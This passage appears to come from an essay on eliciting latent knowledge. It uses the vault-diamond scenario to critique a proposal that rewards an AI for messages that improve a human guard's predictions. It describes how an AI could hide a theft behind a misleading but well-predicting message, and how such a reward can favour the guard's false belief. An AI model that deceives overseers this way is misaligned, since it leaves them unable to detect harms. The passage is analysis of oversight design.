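0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999) ≈ 0.37 nats

The best argument for the group's proposal is that the more a person will observe, and the more varied the observations are, the harder it is for a false story to predict them all. The definition also covers everything the receiver will observe, so a false message that the diamond is safe would give poor predictions to a guard who is going to open the vault. Telling someone the truth may be the shortest way to prepare them for many different observations, for much the same reason that worked steps can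 be a shorter description than a bare total.

But the AI has a third option, which is to say that the picture will look normal, with a one in ten chance that something will slip in front of the lens. The guard's predictions would then be exactly as good as with the true explanation, but the message would never mention that the diamond is gone. Like the bare answer, it gives the reader the prediction without the reason. Covering a wider range of observations makes such a message longer, so under a tight length limit the explanation might eventually be shorter. The diamond problem, however, is about theft that leaves no trace in anything the person will observe, so no amount of observation can separate the honest message from the false one.

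The appendix lists the AI's own belief as the first habit and the labeller's belief as the second, then describes the group's approach as favouring the second. Viteri and colleagues probably meant the first, because they want training to go beyond what people can label. The literal wording still describes the risk fairly well, because a reward for the guard's predictions can be highest when the guard believes what the camera appears to show. Arithmetic avoids this problem because the reader predicts the total, which is what people want to know.
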